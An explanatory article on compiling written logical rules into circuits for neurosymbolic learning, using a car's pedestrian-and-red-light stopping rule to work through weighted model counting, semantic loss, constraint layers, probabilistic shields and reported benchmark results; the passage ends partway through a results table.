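# Whether compiled logical constraints can make learned policies reliably respect rules humans write

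## What does it mean to build a written rule into a learned policy?

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which works on explicit statements and rules. One line of this research starts with a rule that people have already written, such as a traffic regulation. An engineer states the rule as a logical formula, and a program translates the formula into a form that a computer can evaluate quickly. The translated rule then shapes what a neural network learns, what it outputs, or which of its actions are carried out. Researchers call such a rule a constraint. The aim is a system that follows the rule even in situations that its training examples did not cover.

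Examples alone often fail to teach a rule. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) attached logical requirements to a dataset of road scenes and found that the best models of the time often violated them. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) reports that six models' predictions broke the dataset's 243 constraints more than 90% of the time. A typical constraint was that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. These models are old now, but they had learned only from labelled scenes, without any reference to the rules.

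### A rule about stopping

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the field with the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule needs only three symbols, which are named statements that are either true or false: P for "there is a pedestrian", R for "there is a red light" and S for "the car stops". Logicians write the rule as (P ∨ R) → S, which means "P or R implies S".

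*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines the basic terms for discussing such formulas. A literal is a symbol or its negation, so R and ¬R ("not R") are both literals. A world is an assignment of true or false to every symbol. A world satisfies a formula if the formula is true in it, and one formula entails another if every world that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For instance, the stopping rule entails "R implies S". Two formulas are equivalent if they entail each other. The stopping rule is equivalent to (¬P ∨ S) ∧ (¬R ∨ S), or "no pedestrian or the car stops, and no red light or the car stops".

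An implication is false only when its condition is true and its consequence is false. A car that never leaves its parking space therefore satisfies the stopping rule. Marconato and colleagues use a stricter "if and only if" version, which also requires the car to drive when the road is clear. The one-way version is closer to how people tend to write safety rules, but a policy can satisfy it without doing its job well.

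The car has a camera, and a camera delivers pixels, with no P or R among them. Two learned components fill the gap. A perception network takes the image and gives each symbol a probability. A policy takes what the system observes and gives each available action a probability. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use exactly this arrangement for a simulated car, with one network for the actions and another for the facts that matter to safety. In Marconato and colleagues' example the perception network gives a red light probability 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. Suppose that the policy gives stopping 0.7, and treat the three numbers as independent. Each of the eight possible worlds then has a probability, which is the product of three factors:

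| P | R | S | Probability | Rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | 0.024 | yes |
| false | false | true | 0.056 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.216 | no |
| false | true | true | 0.504 | yes |
| true | false | false | 0.006 | no |
| true | false | true | 0.014 | yes |
| true | true | false | 0.054 | no |
| true | true | true | 0.126 | yes |

The probabilities of the five satisfying rows add up to 0.724, which is the probability that the rule holds. This sum is the rule's weighted model count. In logic, a "model" is a satisfying world, and the weights here are probabilities. The sum is easy to do by hand for three symbols, but fifty symbols produce about a quadrillion rows. The methods therefore first translate the formula into a circuit, a compact graph of additions and multiplications that gives the same total.

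The connection between the letter R and actual red lights is called grounding, and the formula does not supply it. A person who reads "red light" in a rule knows what to look for, but inside the system R is one output of a network, and it means whatever training has made that output respond to.

### Three places where the rule can act

The rule can act as a penalty during training. A network learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Xu and colleagues add a second term to this loss, the semantic loss multiplied by a weight w that the engineer picks. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. Here that is −ln 0.724, or about 0.32, and it falls to zero if the policy becomes certain to stop. The penalty by itself does not distinguish this remedy from a change in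 the perception network, which can lower the semantic loss to about 0.20 just by reducing its probability for the red light from 0.9 to 0.5.

Marconato and colleagues point out that after training, the network predicts with an ordinary forward pass that doesn't use the rule. It can still produce invalid outputs unless the penalty reached exactly zero in training, and even a zero penalty may not carry over to new inputs.

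The rule can instead become part of the network, as a final layer that gives zero probability to every output that breaks it. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built a layer of this kind and reported perfect constraint satisfaction on tasks such as finding paths and ranking preferences. Applied to the table, such a layer deletes the three rows marked "no" and divides the rest by 0.724 so that they again add up to one. Stopping now has probability 0.967. The remaining 0.033 sits entirely on the top row, where the car drives on and P and R are both false. If the car draws its output at random from this distribution, it will drive on about once in thirty times, and each time its symbols will show a clear road, although the perception network had put the chance of a pedestrian or a red light at 92%. Every one of those outputs satisfies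 the rule. (A car that takes the single most probable row will stop.)

Finally, a shield can enforce the rule from outside the network. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines a shield as a mechanism that monitors proposed actions at run time and overrides them where necessary, while treating the policy as a black box. Building a shield requires knowing more than the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early work on the method, says its main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

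Early shields either allow an action or forbid it, so they forbid driving on if R is true. Yang and colleagues object that noisy sensors do not support such certainty. Their shield multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, and then rescales. Stopping is always safe under the rule, so it keeps its 0.7. Driving on is safe only if there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, which has probability 0.08, so its 0.3 shrinks to 0.024. Rescaling gives 0.967 for stopping and 0.033 for driving on. These figures match the layer's because both calculations condition on the rule being true. A shield differs from the layer in where it sits and in having to handle a sequence of actions whose consequences may arrive several steps later.

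### What "reliably" could mean

In the weakest sense, a system respects a rule reliably if it breaks the rule less often than it did before. A training penalty can achieve this. Cutting violations from 90% of cases to 9% would be a large improvement for software that tags road scenes, but a pedestrian on a crossing still couldn't rely on it.

A stronger reading is that no output ever violates the rule, as far as the system's own symbols go. Constraint layers achieve this, and the proof is mathematical: an output with probability zero does not occur. The strongest reading concerns the street. There, one wants to know that the chance of the car driving past a real pedestrian or a real red light is below some stated number. (Strictly, this does not include the previous reading, because a system could meet a 1% limit on the street while its symbols break the rule now and then. It is the strongest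 in the sense that it covers what the rule was for.)

These last two readings correspond to two kinds of guarantee. A guarantee over symbols is a proof that the rule holds among the system's own true-or-false statements. A guarantee about the world is a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the rule holds for the things those statements are supposed to describe. Getting from the first to the second requires establishing how often the perception network is wrong. Suppose the network marks R false for one red light in two hundred, with no pedestrian around. The car can drive through that light even with a flawless constraint layer, because "P false, R false, S false" is a permitted row.

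The research literature does not always distinguish the two, although careful authors do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) defines an action's safety as the probability that it is safe "according to the encoded specification" and a description of the situation, and a neural network may supply the facts in that description. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on shields often assumed perfect sensors, which they call unrealistic. Marconato and colleagues consider a tool that formally verifies whether a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The tool can check only the symbol named "pedestrian". If that symbol responds to something else, the proof is still valid but provides little information about pedestrians. Training can produce this mismatch even when the model gets every label right, a failure called a reasoning shortcut.

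A guarantee over symbols is still useful. It removes one source of failure completely, so an investigator who finds the car in the middle of a junction can go straight to the perception network. For some tasks, the rule concerns only the symbols. When a network outputs a route through a map, for example, a proof over the symbols settles whether the route obeys the rule "the chosen road segments form an unbroken path". When a rule mentions something the system has to perceive, such a proof can't show that the system perceived it correctly.

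### How the field got here

Translating formulas ahead of time predates its use with neural networks. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compared more than a dozen target forms by how compact they are and which questions a computer can answer quickly from them. All of these forms let a computer do the slow work once, in advance, so that it can answer many later queries quickly. *On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting* (Chavira and Darwiche, 2008) surveyed and tested a way of turning questions about probability into sums over satisfying worlds, which gave compiled formulas a use in reasoning under uncertainty. Work with neural networks followed in 2018, when Xu and colleagues published the semantic loss at a conference and *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network's outputs as probabilities inside a logic program. In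 DeepProbLog's best-known demonstration, the system received pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The program contained the definition of addition, and the network learned to recognise the digits without labels for individual digits. Some of the same researchers, at KU Leuven and the University of California, Los Angeles, also worked on the probabilistic shields and semantic probabilistic layers of 2022 and 2023.

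### What researchers promise now

In November 2025, 23 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, for Seminar 25452 on practical uses of neurosymbolic AI. *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, the seminar's report by Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen, lists what one working group saw as the field's key promises. Two of these were controllability, "including safety guarantees and reliability", and better generalisation to unfamiliar data while the symbolic constraints stay in force. However, the report also notes that the field relies on synthetic problems such as adding handwritten digits, and its working group on health care concluded that neurosymbolic systems may help with trustworthiness but do not guarantee it.

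A paper that grew out of the seminar turns these promises into a scheme. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, describe systems along four dimensions: reasoning, assurances, interfacing (how people and the system exchange knowledge) and learning. The assurances dimension is the one that bears on written rules, and it runs through five positions. At the bottom are networks trained without any requirements, which need external validation. Next come relaxed constraints, where a requirement enters training in a softened, differentiable form. Then there is a mixed position, followed by systems whose outputs someone verifies afterwards and, at the top, systems verified by design. Layers that assign zero probability to forbidden outputs belong to the middle of this range. (The paper calls them "shield layers", although in the usual terminology they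 are constraint layers and a shield is something else.)

Discussing programs that predict missing facts in a database, Chiatti and colleagues write that minimising a loss that includes penalties makes a correct prediction more likely but "does not provide guarantees", whereas a later check that deletes offending predictions would. Their example of strong assurance is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid steps. The example is fair but easier than driving, because a formal proof does not require the system to recognise pedestrians or other objects in the world. The scale ranks systems by how firmly they hold to a formal requirement, not by whether they ground its terms correctly, so a car could rank high and still miss red lights. Chiatti and colleagues come closest to this concern in their discussion of physics,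 where they note that built-in assurances rely on the assumed structure being correct and can degrade when it is not.

Chiatti and colleagues also call the balance between assurances and the barriers to scaling them a core open challenge, especially in complex real-world deployments. Work from late 2026 supports this view, since *Casper* (2026) still aims for a layer that guarantees compliance, scales, and needs no engineering for each new problem beyond writing down the constraints. The RAIL scheme is presented as qualitative, with no numbers yet and a call for the community to supply formal definitions and concrete metrics. At the seminar, Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services suggested stating soundness in "nines", as computing contracts do for availability, so that "five nines" would mean 99.999% sound. For the car at the junction, such a figure would have to count missed red lights as well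 as faulty deductions.

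## How does a rule become a circuit that a network can train through?

Training adjusts a neural network in small steps. To use a rule in training, a program has to measure how well the network's outputs satisfy it and calculate how that measure changes when each output changes slightly. A logical formula is only true or false, so it can't measure small improvements. The weighted model count can, because it turns the formula into a probability that varies smoothly with the network's outputs.

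### The weighted model count

Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, define the count for a formula φ and a function w that gives every literal a number:

WMC(φ, w) = Σ ∏ w(l)

The sum runs over all worlds that satisfy φ, and the product runs over the literals l that are true in each world. When the weights are probabilities (p for a symbol and 1 − p for its negation), the total is the 0.724 from the stopping example, where P has probability 0.2, R has 0.9 and S has 0.7. If every weight is 1, the total is the number of satisfying worlds, which is five for the stopping rule.

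The count is exact if the symbols are independent given the input image, but any errors in the probabilities it uses carry over into the result.

Each new symbol doubles the number of worlds, and skipping the ones that break the rule doesn't help much. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) gives the example of a 9×9 Sudoku, where only a tiny fraction of the 9^81 ways to fill the grid are valid, but that still leaves 6.67 × 10^21 grids. A program would also have to repeat the sum for every training example.

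### Why the formula cannot be used as it stands

Replacing every "and" in the formula with multiplication, every "or" with addition and every literal with its weight does not always give a valid probability. For the stopping rule written as (¬P ∨ S) ∧ (¬R ∨ S), the result is (0.8 + 0.7) × (0.1 + 0.7) = 1.2, which is greater than 1.

The same rule can be written as S ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬R), "the car stops, or there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light". The shortcut then gives 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.78, which is closer to 0.724 but still 0.056 too high. The excess is the probability of the world in which the car stops and there is no pedestrian and no red light. That world makes both sides of the "or" true, so the addition counts it twice.

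Double counting also explains part of the error in the first version and is easy to correct there. The clause ¬P ∨ S fails only if there is a pedestrian and the car doesn't stop, so its probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. The other clause has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73. Their product is 0.686, which is now too low. Multiplying probabilities is right for independent statements, but these clauses share the symbol S, and both are true whenever the car stops.

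Many systems accept this error and multiply the clauses anyway. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* points out that the product is correct only if the clauses share no symbols, and can otherwise be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose the car must stop for any of twenty hazards, each present with probability one half, and it stops with probability one half. The true count is just over 0.5, but the product of the twenty clauses is about 0.003. Networks often learn well from the approximation anyway, as the same paper acknowledges. In its experiments, more accurate counts improved learning mainly where the clauses were tightly connected.

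Another problem is that the result depends on how someone writes the rule. In logic, "φ and φ" means the same as φ, but Maene and De Raedt (2025), in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*, note that the two can differ once arithmetic replaces the logical operations. If an engineer lists the red-light clause twice by mistake, the result falls from 0.686 to 0.501, although the car's obligations haven't changed. Xu and colleagues found a severe case when they tried fuzzy logic, which also replaces logical operations with arithmetic, on the rule that exactly one output must be true. One way of writing the rule gave a value of 1 whatever the network predicted. Another stayed within 0.01 of 1, and they could not get a useful training signal from either.

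### Conditions that make the arithmetic correct

Knowledge compilation solves the problem by rewriting the formula as an equivalent circuit on which the shortcut gives the right answer. The starting point is negation normal form (NNF), in which "not" applies only to single symbols. Darwiche and Marquis define an NNF sentence as a directed graph without cycles. Its leaves are literals or the constants true and false, each internal node is an "and" or an "or", and its size is the number of edges. Any formula can be written in NNF, and both versions of the stopping rule above already are, so the circuit has to meet further conditions.

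A circuit is decomposable if the inputs to each "and" node have no symbols in common. The version S ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬R) is decomposable because its only "and" joins ¬P to ¬R, but the two-clause version is not, because S appears in both clauses. When the inputs share no symbols, every satisfying world of one can be combined with every satisfying world of the other, and the probability of the conjunction is the product of their probabilities.

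Determinism requires that no two inputs to the same "or" node be true in the same world. S ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬R) fails this requirement. When the inputs exclude each other, adding their probabilities counts no world twice and so gives the probability of the disjunction.

Adding one literal repairs the stopping rule:

S ∨ (¬S ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬R)

In words, the car stops, or it does not stop and there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light. This is equivalent to the original rule, but its two cases can no longer overlap. The arithmetic is now 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.724, the same total as in the eight-row table.

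In a larger circuit, each leaf holds the probability of its literal. If a node's inputs hold the correct probabilities for their parts of the formula, decomposability and determinism ensure that the node does too. Applying this from the leaves upwards shows that the top node holds the probability of the whole rule. Each edge needs one addition or multiplication, so the computation time is proportional to the circuit's size. A circuit with both properties is called a d-DNNF, for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) states that decomposability alone is enough to decide in linear time whether a rule can be satisfied, and that adding determinism makes it efficient to count the assignments that satisfy it.

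The last condition, smoothness, requires all inputs to an "or" node to mention the same symbols. The stopping circuit is not smooth, because one case mentions only S and the other mentions all three symbols. This doesn't affect probabilities, because each missing symbol would contribute a factor of p + (1 − p) = 1. It matters for other weights. With every weight set to 1, the circuit gives 1 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 2, although the rule has five satisfying worlds. A compiler can fix this by joining (P ∨ ¬P) and (R ∨ ¬R) to the first case, which then counts for 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 and brings the total to five. Darwiche's *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* shows that these additions preserve the other two properties and enlarge the circuit by at most a factor proportional to the number of symbols.

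A circuit for three symbols saves little work, but larger circuits save a great deal because many worlds can share the same intermediate results. Consider the rule that exactly one of n outputs is true. The direct formula for its probability has n products of n factors each, but a circuit can go through the outputs in order and keep two running values: the probability that none has been true so far, and the probability that exactly one has. Each output takes a handful of operations, so fifty outputs take a few hundred, compared with 2,500 factors in the formula. Xu and colleagues report the same improvement, from time proportional to n² to time proportional to n. Not every rule has this much repetition, and Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) warn in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* that in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the rule. However,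 they find that the constraints people use tend to have enough repeated structure to make compilation feasible.

### How a compiler builds the circuit

One family of compilers works from the top down, splitting the rule into cases. For the stopping rule, suppose the compiler starts with S. If S is true, the rule is satisfied. If S is false, the remaining formula is ¬P ∧ ¬R, whose two parts share no symbols and can be handled separately. Together, these cases form the circuit above. On a larger rule, the compiler keeps splitting each remaining formula and stores its results, so it can reuse a circuit if the same formula comes up again.

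Starting with a different symbol gives a different circuit. If the compiler branches on P, then R, then S, it produces (P ∧ S) ∨ (¬P ∧ ((R ∧ S) ∨ ¬R)). This circuit computes 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1), which is again 0.724. The way someone wrote the rule can affect the size of the compiled circuit but not the number it computes.

Other compilers work from the bottom up, compiling each clause separately and then combining the results. Darwiche notes that these compilers accept more general kinds of formula than top-down compilers but tend to need more memory.

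Three kinds of circuit are common in this field, and they differ in how strictly they organise the cases:

- An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) asks about one symbol at a time, and the symbols come in the same order along every path. The circuit that asks about P, R and S in turn is an example.
- A sentential decision diagram (SDD) can split on whole statements, as long as exactly one of them is true in any world. For the stopping rule it could ask "is there any hazard?", which gives ((P ∨ R) ∧ S) ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬R). The chance of at least one hazard is 0.92, so the count is 0.92 × 0.7 + 0.08 = 0.724. (Inside the circuit, P ∨ R becomes P ∨ (¬P ∧ R), so that its cases do not overlap.) A binary tree over the symbols fixes how the circuit may group them.
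- A d-DNNF has to be decomposable and deterministic but follows no fixed order or grouping.

OBDDs are a special case of SDDs, which are a special case of d-DNNFs. Darwiche reports that for some rules, each step to a more general form makes the circuit exponentially smaller. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) adapts an older OBDD method to produce SDDs, since fewer nodes mean less computation in every round of training.

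An advantage of the stricter forms is that a program can join two SDDs with "and" in polynomial time if they use the same tree, because their structures are then compatible. *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits* (2019) identifies this as the property that supports bottom-up compilation. When a rulebook grows, an engineer can compile the new rule and join it to the existing circuit, although repeated joining can still make the circuit very large.

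None of these forms is meant for people to read. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish the languages people write knowledge in from the target languages a compiler translates it into, and observe that the most powerful target languages are unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly. A safety engineer can review the sentence "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, the car stops", but would have trouble reviewing a circuit with a million nodes, so the engineer has to rely on the compiler to preserve the rule's meaning.

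### Finding the gradient

Training through the circuit requires the gradient of the count, which is the list of the count's derivatives with respect to each symbol's probability. Each derivative measures how fast the probability of satisfying the rule changes as the network raises that symbol's probability.

The derivation given by Maene and colleagues takes two lines. Choose a symbol x with probability p, and write φ|x for the rule with x set to true and φ|¬x for the rule with x set to false. Every satisfying world falls under one of these cases, so

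WMC(φ) = p × WMC(φ|x) + (1 − p) × WMC(φ|¬x)

Neither count on the right depends on p, because x no longer appears in either formula. Differentiating with respect to p leaves

∂WMC(φ)/∂p = WMC(φ|x) − WMC(φ|¬x)

The derivative is the count with the symbol true minus the count with it false. For the stopping rule, the values are:

| Symbol | Count if true | Count if false | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
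| S (car stops) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| R (red light) | 0.7 | 0.94 | −0.24 |
| P (pedestrian) | 0.7 | 0.73 | −0.03 |

The two counts for S are the safety probabilities from the shield example: 1 for stopping and 0.08 for driving on. The value for P is small because a red light is already so likely that a pedestrian rarely changes what the car has to do. The count is linear in each probability, so these figures hold for changes of any size as long as the other probabilities stay fixed. For example, raising the probability of stopping from 0.7 to 0.8 adds exactly 0.092 to the count.

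The semantic loss takes a logarithm, so its derivatives are these derivatives divided by −0.724, which gives about −1.27 for S, 0.33 for R and 0.04 for P. Because the values for R and P are positive, the penalty can also act on the perception network. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing a neural network's gradients, then carries the derivatives back to the network's parameters.

### All the derivatives in one backward pass

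Using the formula directly would take two counts per symbol, but one backward pass through the circuit finds all the derivatives. The pass starts at the top with the value 1 and moves down. An "or" node passes the value it receives unchanged to each input, because increasing any term of a sum increases the sum by the same amount. An "and" node passes each input the value it receives multiplied by the weights of the other inputs.

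In the stopping circuit, the top "or" passes 1 to the leaf S and 1 to the "and" node. The "and" node then passes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to ¬S, 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to ¬P and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to ¬R. A negated literal has weight 1 − p, which falls as p rises, so the value passed to it is subtracted. The derivative for S is therefore 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. P and R appear only in negated form, so their derivatives are −0.03 and −0.24. The three derivatives match the table, and the program found them without calculating the six separate counts. If several nodes use the same part of a circuit, the values they pass to it are added.

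For each input of an "and" node, the backward pass needs the product of all the other inputs. Computing each product separately is slow for nodes with many inputs, because the time grows with the square of the number of inputs. Dividing the full product by each input would be faster, but it fails if an input is zero. Maene and De Raedt's algorithm keeps one running product from the left and another from the right, then multiplies the two at each position. They prove that the whole backward pass takes time proportional to the number of edges and memory proportional to the number of nodes.

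The technique is older than its use with neural networks. Darwiche introduced the two passes for belief-revision programs, which must count the possibilities that remain after they add, withdraw or reverse an assumption. The passes also give each symbol's probability given that the rule holds. For stopping, this is 0.7 × 1 / 0.724, or 0.967, as before.

### Compiling once and evaluating often

Compilation uses the rule but not the probabilities, so the same circuit can be reused throughout training as the network's outputs change with every example and every adjustment. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *KLay*, call this approach "compile once and evaluate often"; it spreads the work of compilation over all the training steps. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) does the same for ontologies, which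 are formal descriptions of categories and their relations. It compiles each ontology into an SDD once, then feeds new network outputs into the SDD throughout training. If someone changes the rule, the compiler has to update the circuit or build a new one.

The repeated evaluations can take little computation. In the benchmarks of *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), the evaluations took a few thousand operations per example, and the circuits needed less memory than the neural network. Programs usually do this arithmetic with logarithms, because the product of thousands of probabilities can be too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. Multiplying probabilities then becomes adding their logarithms, while adding probabilities requires a slightly more complicated operation.

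Speed also depends on the software. Graphics processors work best on large, regular blocks of numbers, but a compiled rule is irregular, and most of its nodes have few connections. KLay sorts the nodes into layers by their height in the circuit and computes each layer in parallel. In one test, a path-finding task on a 12×12 map, the circuit had about 1.1 million nodes. With a batch of 128 examples, processing the nodes one at a time on a graphics processor took 18.9 seconds for a forward and backward pass, which was slower than on an ordinary processor. KLay took 1.6 milliseconds, less than the 2.8 milliseconds the neural network itself took. *XLOG* (2026) runs the compilation on the graphics processor too.

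## Does penalising rule-breaking in training make a network obey?

A training penalty reduces violations but does not rule them out. How much it helps depends on the penalty, the training data and how a program turns the network's probabilities into decisions. The semantic loss is the natural starting point because it uses the same count that a compiled circuit computes.

### The semantic loss and its axioms

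For a rule φ and a network that gives symbol number i the probability pᵢ, Xu and colleagues define the semantic loss as

L(φ, p) ∝ −log Σ ∏ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

The sum is the weighted model count. For each world, the first product covers the true symbols and the second covers the false ones. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula does not fix the scale of the loss because the engineer multiplies the loss by a weight anyway. With natural logarithms and a factor of 1, the loss for the stopping rule is 0.32, as computed earlier.

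Why a logarithm of a probability, and not some other measure of disobedience? Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a list of axioms, most of which are hard to object to:

- If one rule entails another, the stricter rule never has the lower loss. The stopping rule entails "R implies S", and their losses are 0.323 and 0.315. This axiom is called monotonicity.
- A statement that is true in every world has zero loss. So does a definite output when the rule describes exactly that output.
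- If the rule is a single symbol, the loss is proportional to −log p, which is the usual loss for a labelled example. A label is then just a very short rule.
- If two rules share no symbols, the loss for both together is the sum of their losses.

Two symmetry axioms require the loss L to stay the same when we rename the symbols or swap every symbol for its negation. The last axiom applies to two rules, φ and ψ, that no world satisfies together. It requires that, for some constant K, the value of K^(−L) for "φ or ψ" equals the sum of its values for φ and for ψ.

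The uniqueness theorem states that the semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies all the axioms. The proof shows that K^(−L) obeys the standard axioms of probability, so L must be minus the logarithm of a probability. This step relies heavily on the technical axiom, which Xu and colleagues motivate by observing that the loss for a single world already has the form of a log-probability. Someone who sees no reason for a penalty to behave like a probability could reject that axiom and choose another penalty.

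Monotonicity alone implies that equivalent rules get the same loss, because they entail each other and so neither can have a lower loss than the other. An engineer who lists the red-light clause twice, or states the rule as S ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬R), therefore trains the network the same way as before.

### Penalties from fuzzy logic

Many other penalties come from fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In probabilistic soft logic, "a and b" has the value max(0, a + b − 1) and "a or b" has min(1, a + b). Marconato and colleagues explain that Logic Tensor Networks use multiplication for "and" by default. DL2 instead uses losses, where zero means true. According to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), it adds losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or". Repeating a clause joined by "and" in DL2 therefore doubles the amount that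 clause adds to the penalty.

The dependence on wording seen in the stopping rule can be extreme. Suppose that exactly one of three outputs must be true, and that the network gives each a probability of 1/3. One way to write this rule is to list the permitted cases, in which only the first, only the second or only the third output is true. Probabilistic soft logic gives this version the value 0, meaning completely false. Another version states that at least one output is true and that no two are true together. Its value is 1, meaning completely true. The actual probability that the rule holds is 3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.444.

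Marconato and colleagues point out that for some rules, a fuzzy score reaches its maximum at values that do not correspond to any valid true-or-false answer. The second version also has this problem. A network that gives three options equal weight already has a perfect score, so the penalty does nothing to change it.

Xu and colleagues tried to train with fuzzy logic and failed, but their second encoding has exactly this flaw. The first encoding, as printed in their appendix, is true when exactly *two* of three outputs are true. If the outputs add up to one, its value never changes, whereas a correct list of cases would score higher as the network became more confident. The mistake may only be a misprint, but the experiment is weaker evidence against fuzzy logic than it appears.

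Fuzzy penalties have a speed advantage because they need no compilation. *NASP-T* (2025), a system for classifying aviation safety reports, penalises a violation of "a implies b" by max(0, p_a − p_b), which takes one subtraction and one comparison. It weights each rule by how often it holds, for example 0.85 for "engine failure implies emergency landing". *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024) found that a similar relaxation was about as accurate as methods based on symbolic solvers and, with one exception, trained much faster. DL2 can also express comparisons between numbers, which propositional logic cannot do directly. However, Marconato and colleagues note that Logic Tensor Networks get stuck in poor solutions more easily than probabilistic methods.

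Another way to avoid compilation is to draw random outputs from the network and count how many obey the rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) describes DomiKnowS, a programming framework that offers this option. Sampling works poorly when valid outputs are rare, because the draws then usually include none.

Exact computation seems to help accuracy somewhat where it is feasible. In their 2024 chapter, Ahmed and colleagues trained networks to find entities and their relations in text, using between 3 and 75 labelled examples per relation. The semantic loss beat a fuzzy penalty in 12 of 14 comparisons. On news and other general text, with 15 labelled examples per relation, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) was 27.4 with the semantic loss and 21.8 with the fuzzy penalty, but most gaps were smaller.

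### What penalties have achieved

The first experiments with the semantic loss, from 2018, tested two benefits, one of which was learning from unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and kept the labels of only 100 training images. The rule was that exactly one of the ten outputs is true. This rule doesn't specify which digit an image shows, but the loss is low only if the network puts nearly all its probability on one digit, so applying it to unlabelled images pushes the network towards confident and consistent answers. Average accuracy over ten runs rose from 78.46% to 98.38%.

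Most of that gain apparently came from pushing the network towards confident predictions rather than from the rule itself, since penalising uncertainty without any rule reached 96.27%. When the network had all the labels, the semantic loss made almost no difference (99.34% without it, 99.36% with it), because a network that fits the labels already satisfies the rule.

The other experiments test obedience more directly. In one, the network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid, and the rule required the edges it chose to form a single unbroken path between them. Xu and colleagues randomly removed a third of the grid's edges in each of 1,600 examples. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of test cases with a valid path from 6.99% to 69.89%, and the share of fully correct answers from 5.62% to 28.51%.

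In the other experiment, the network was given a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict their ranking of four more, using data from 5,000 people. Valid rankings rose from 2.72% to 55.28%, and fully correct ones from 1.01% to 13.59%. In both experiments, the accuracy of the individual outputs fell by about three percentage points. Xu and colleagues deliberately paired simple networks with difficult rules to make the effect visible, so even networks of the time could do better than these figures.

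A later extension targets networks that hesitate between several valid answers. Ahmed and colleagues add a second penalty, the entropy of the network's distribution over valid outputs:

H = −Σ P(y | φ) log P(y | φ)

Here, y runs over the outputs that satisfy the rule φ. The entropy is zero if one valid output has all the probability, and high if many are about equally likely. The compiled circuit makes it fast to compute. At an "and" node, a program adds the entropies of the inputs. At an "or" node, it takes the average entropy of the inputs and adds the uncertainty about which input is true. Ordinary entropy also covers invalid outputs, so penalising it can make a network more confident in an answer that breaks the rule.

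With the extra penalty, the share of valid paths on the grid rose from 69.9% to 91.6%, and that of valid sushi rankings from 69.8% to 96.0%. The 69.8% for sushi is for the semantic loss alone. It is well above the 55.28% of 2018, although the results without any penalty match, so details of training evidently matter. The improvement was much smaller on larger maps from the video game Warcraft II, from 67.4% to 69.8%. Obeying the rule more often also did little for correctness on the grid, where the share of fully correct paths rose only from 28.5% to 30.1%.

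The broadest recent comparison comes from Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. They mainly study whether language models can translate written rules into logic, but they also trained networks on 18 tasks with and without the semantic loss, using formulas known to be correct. In most tasks, an output counted as true if its probability was above 0.5. Some of the averages over five runs were:

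| Task | Valid outputs, no penalty | Valid outputs, semantic loss | F1, no penalty | F1, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 6% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Kand-Logic (puzzles about shapes) | 19% | 21% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of objects) | 63% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| ROAD-R (road scenes) | 65% | 81% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Warcraft paths | 86% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.77 |

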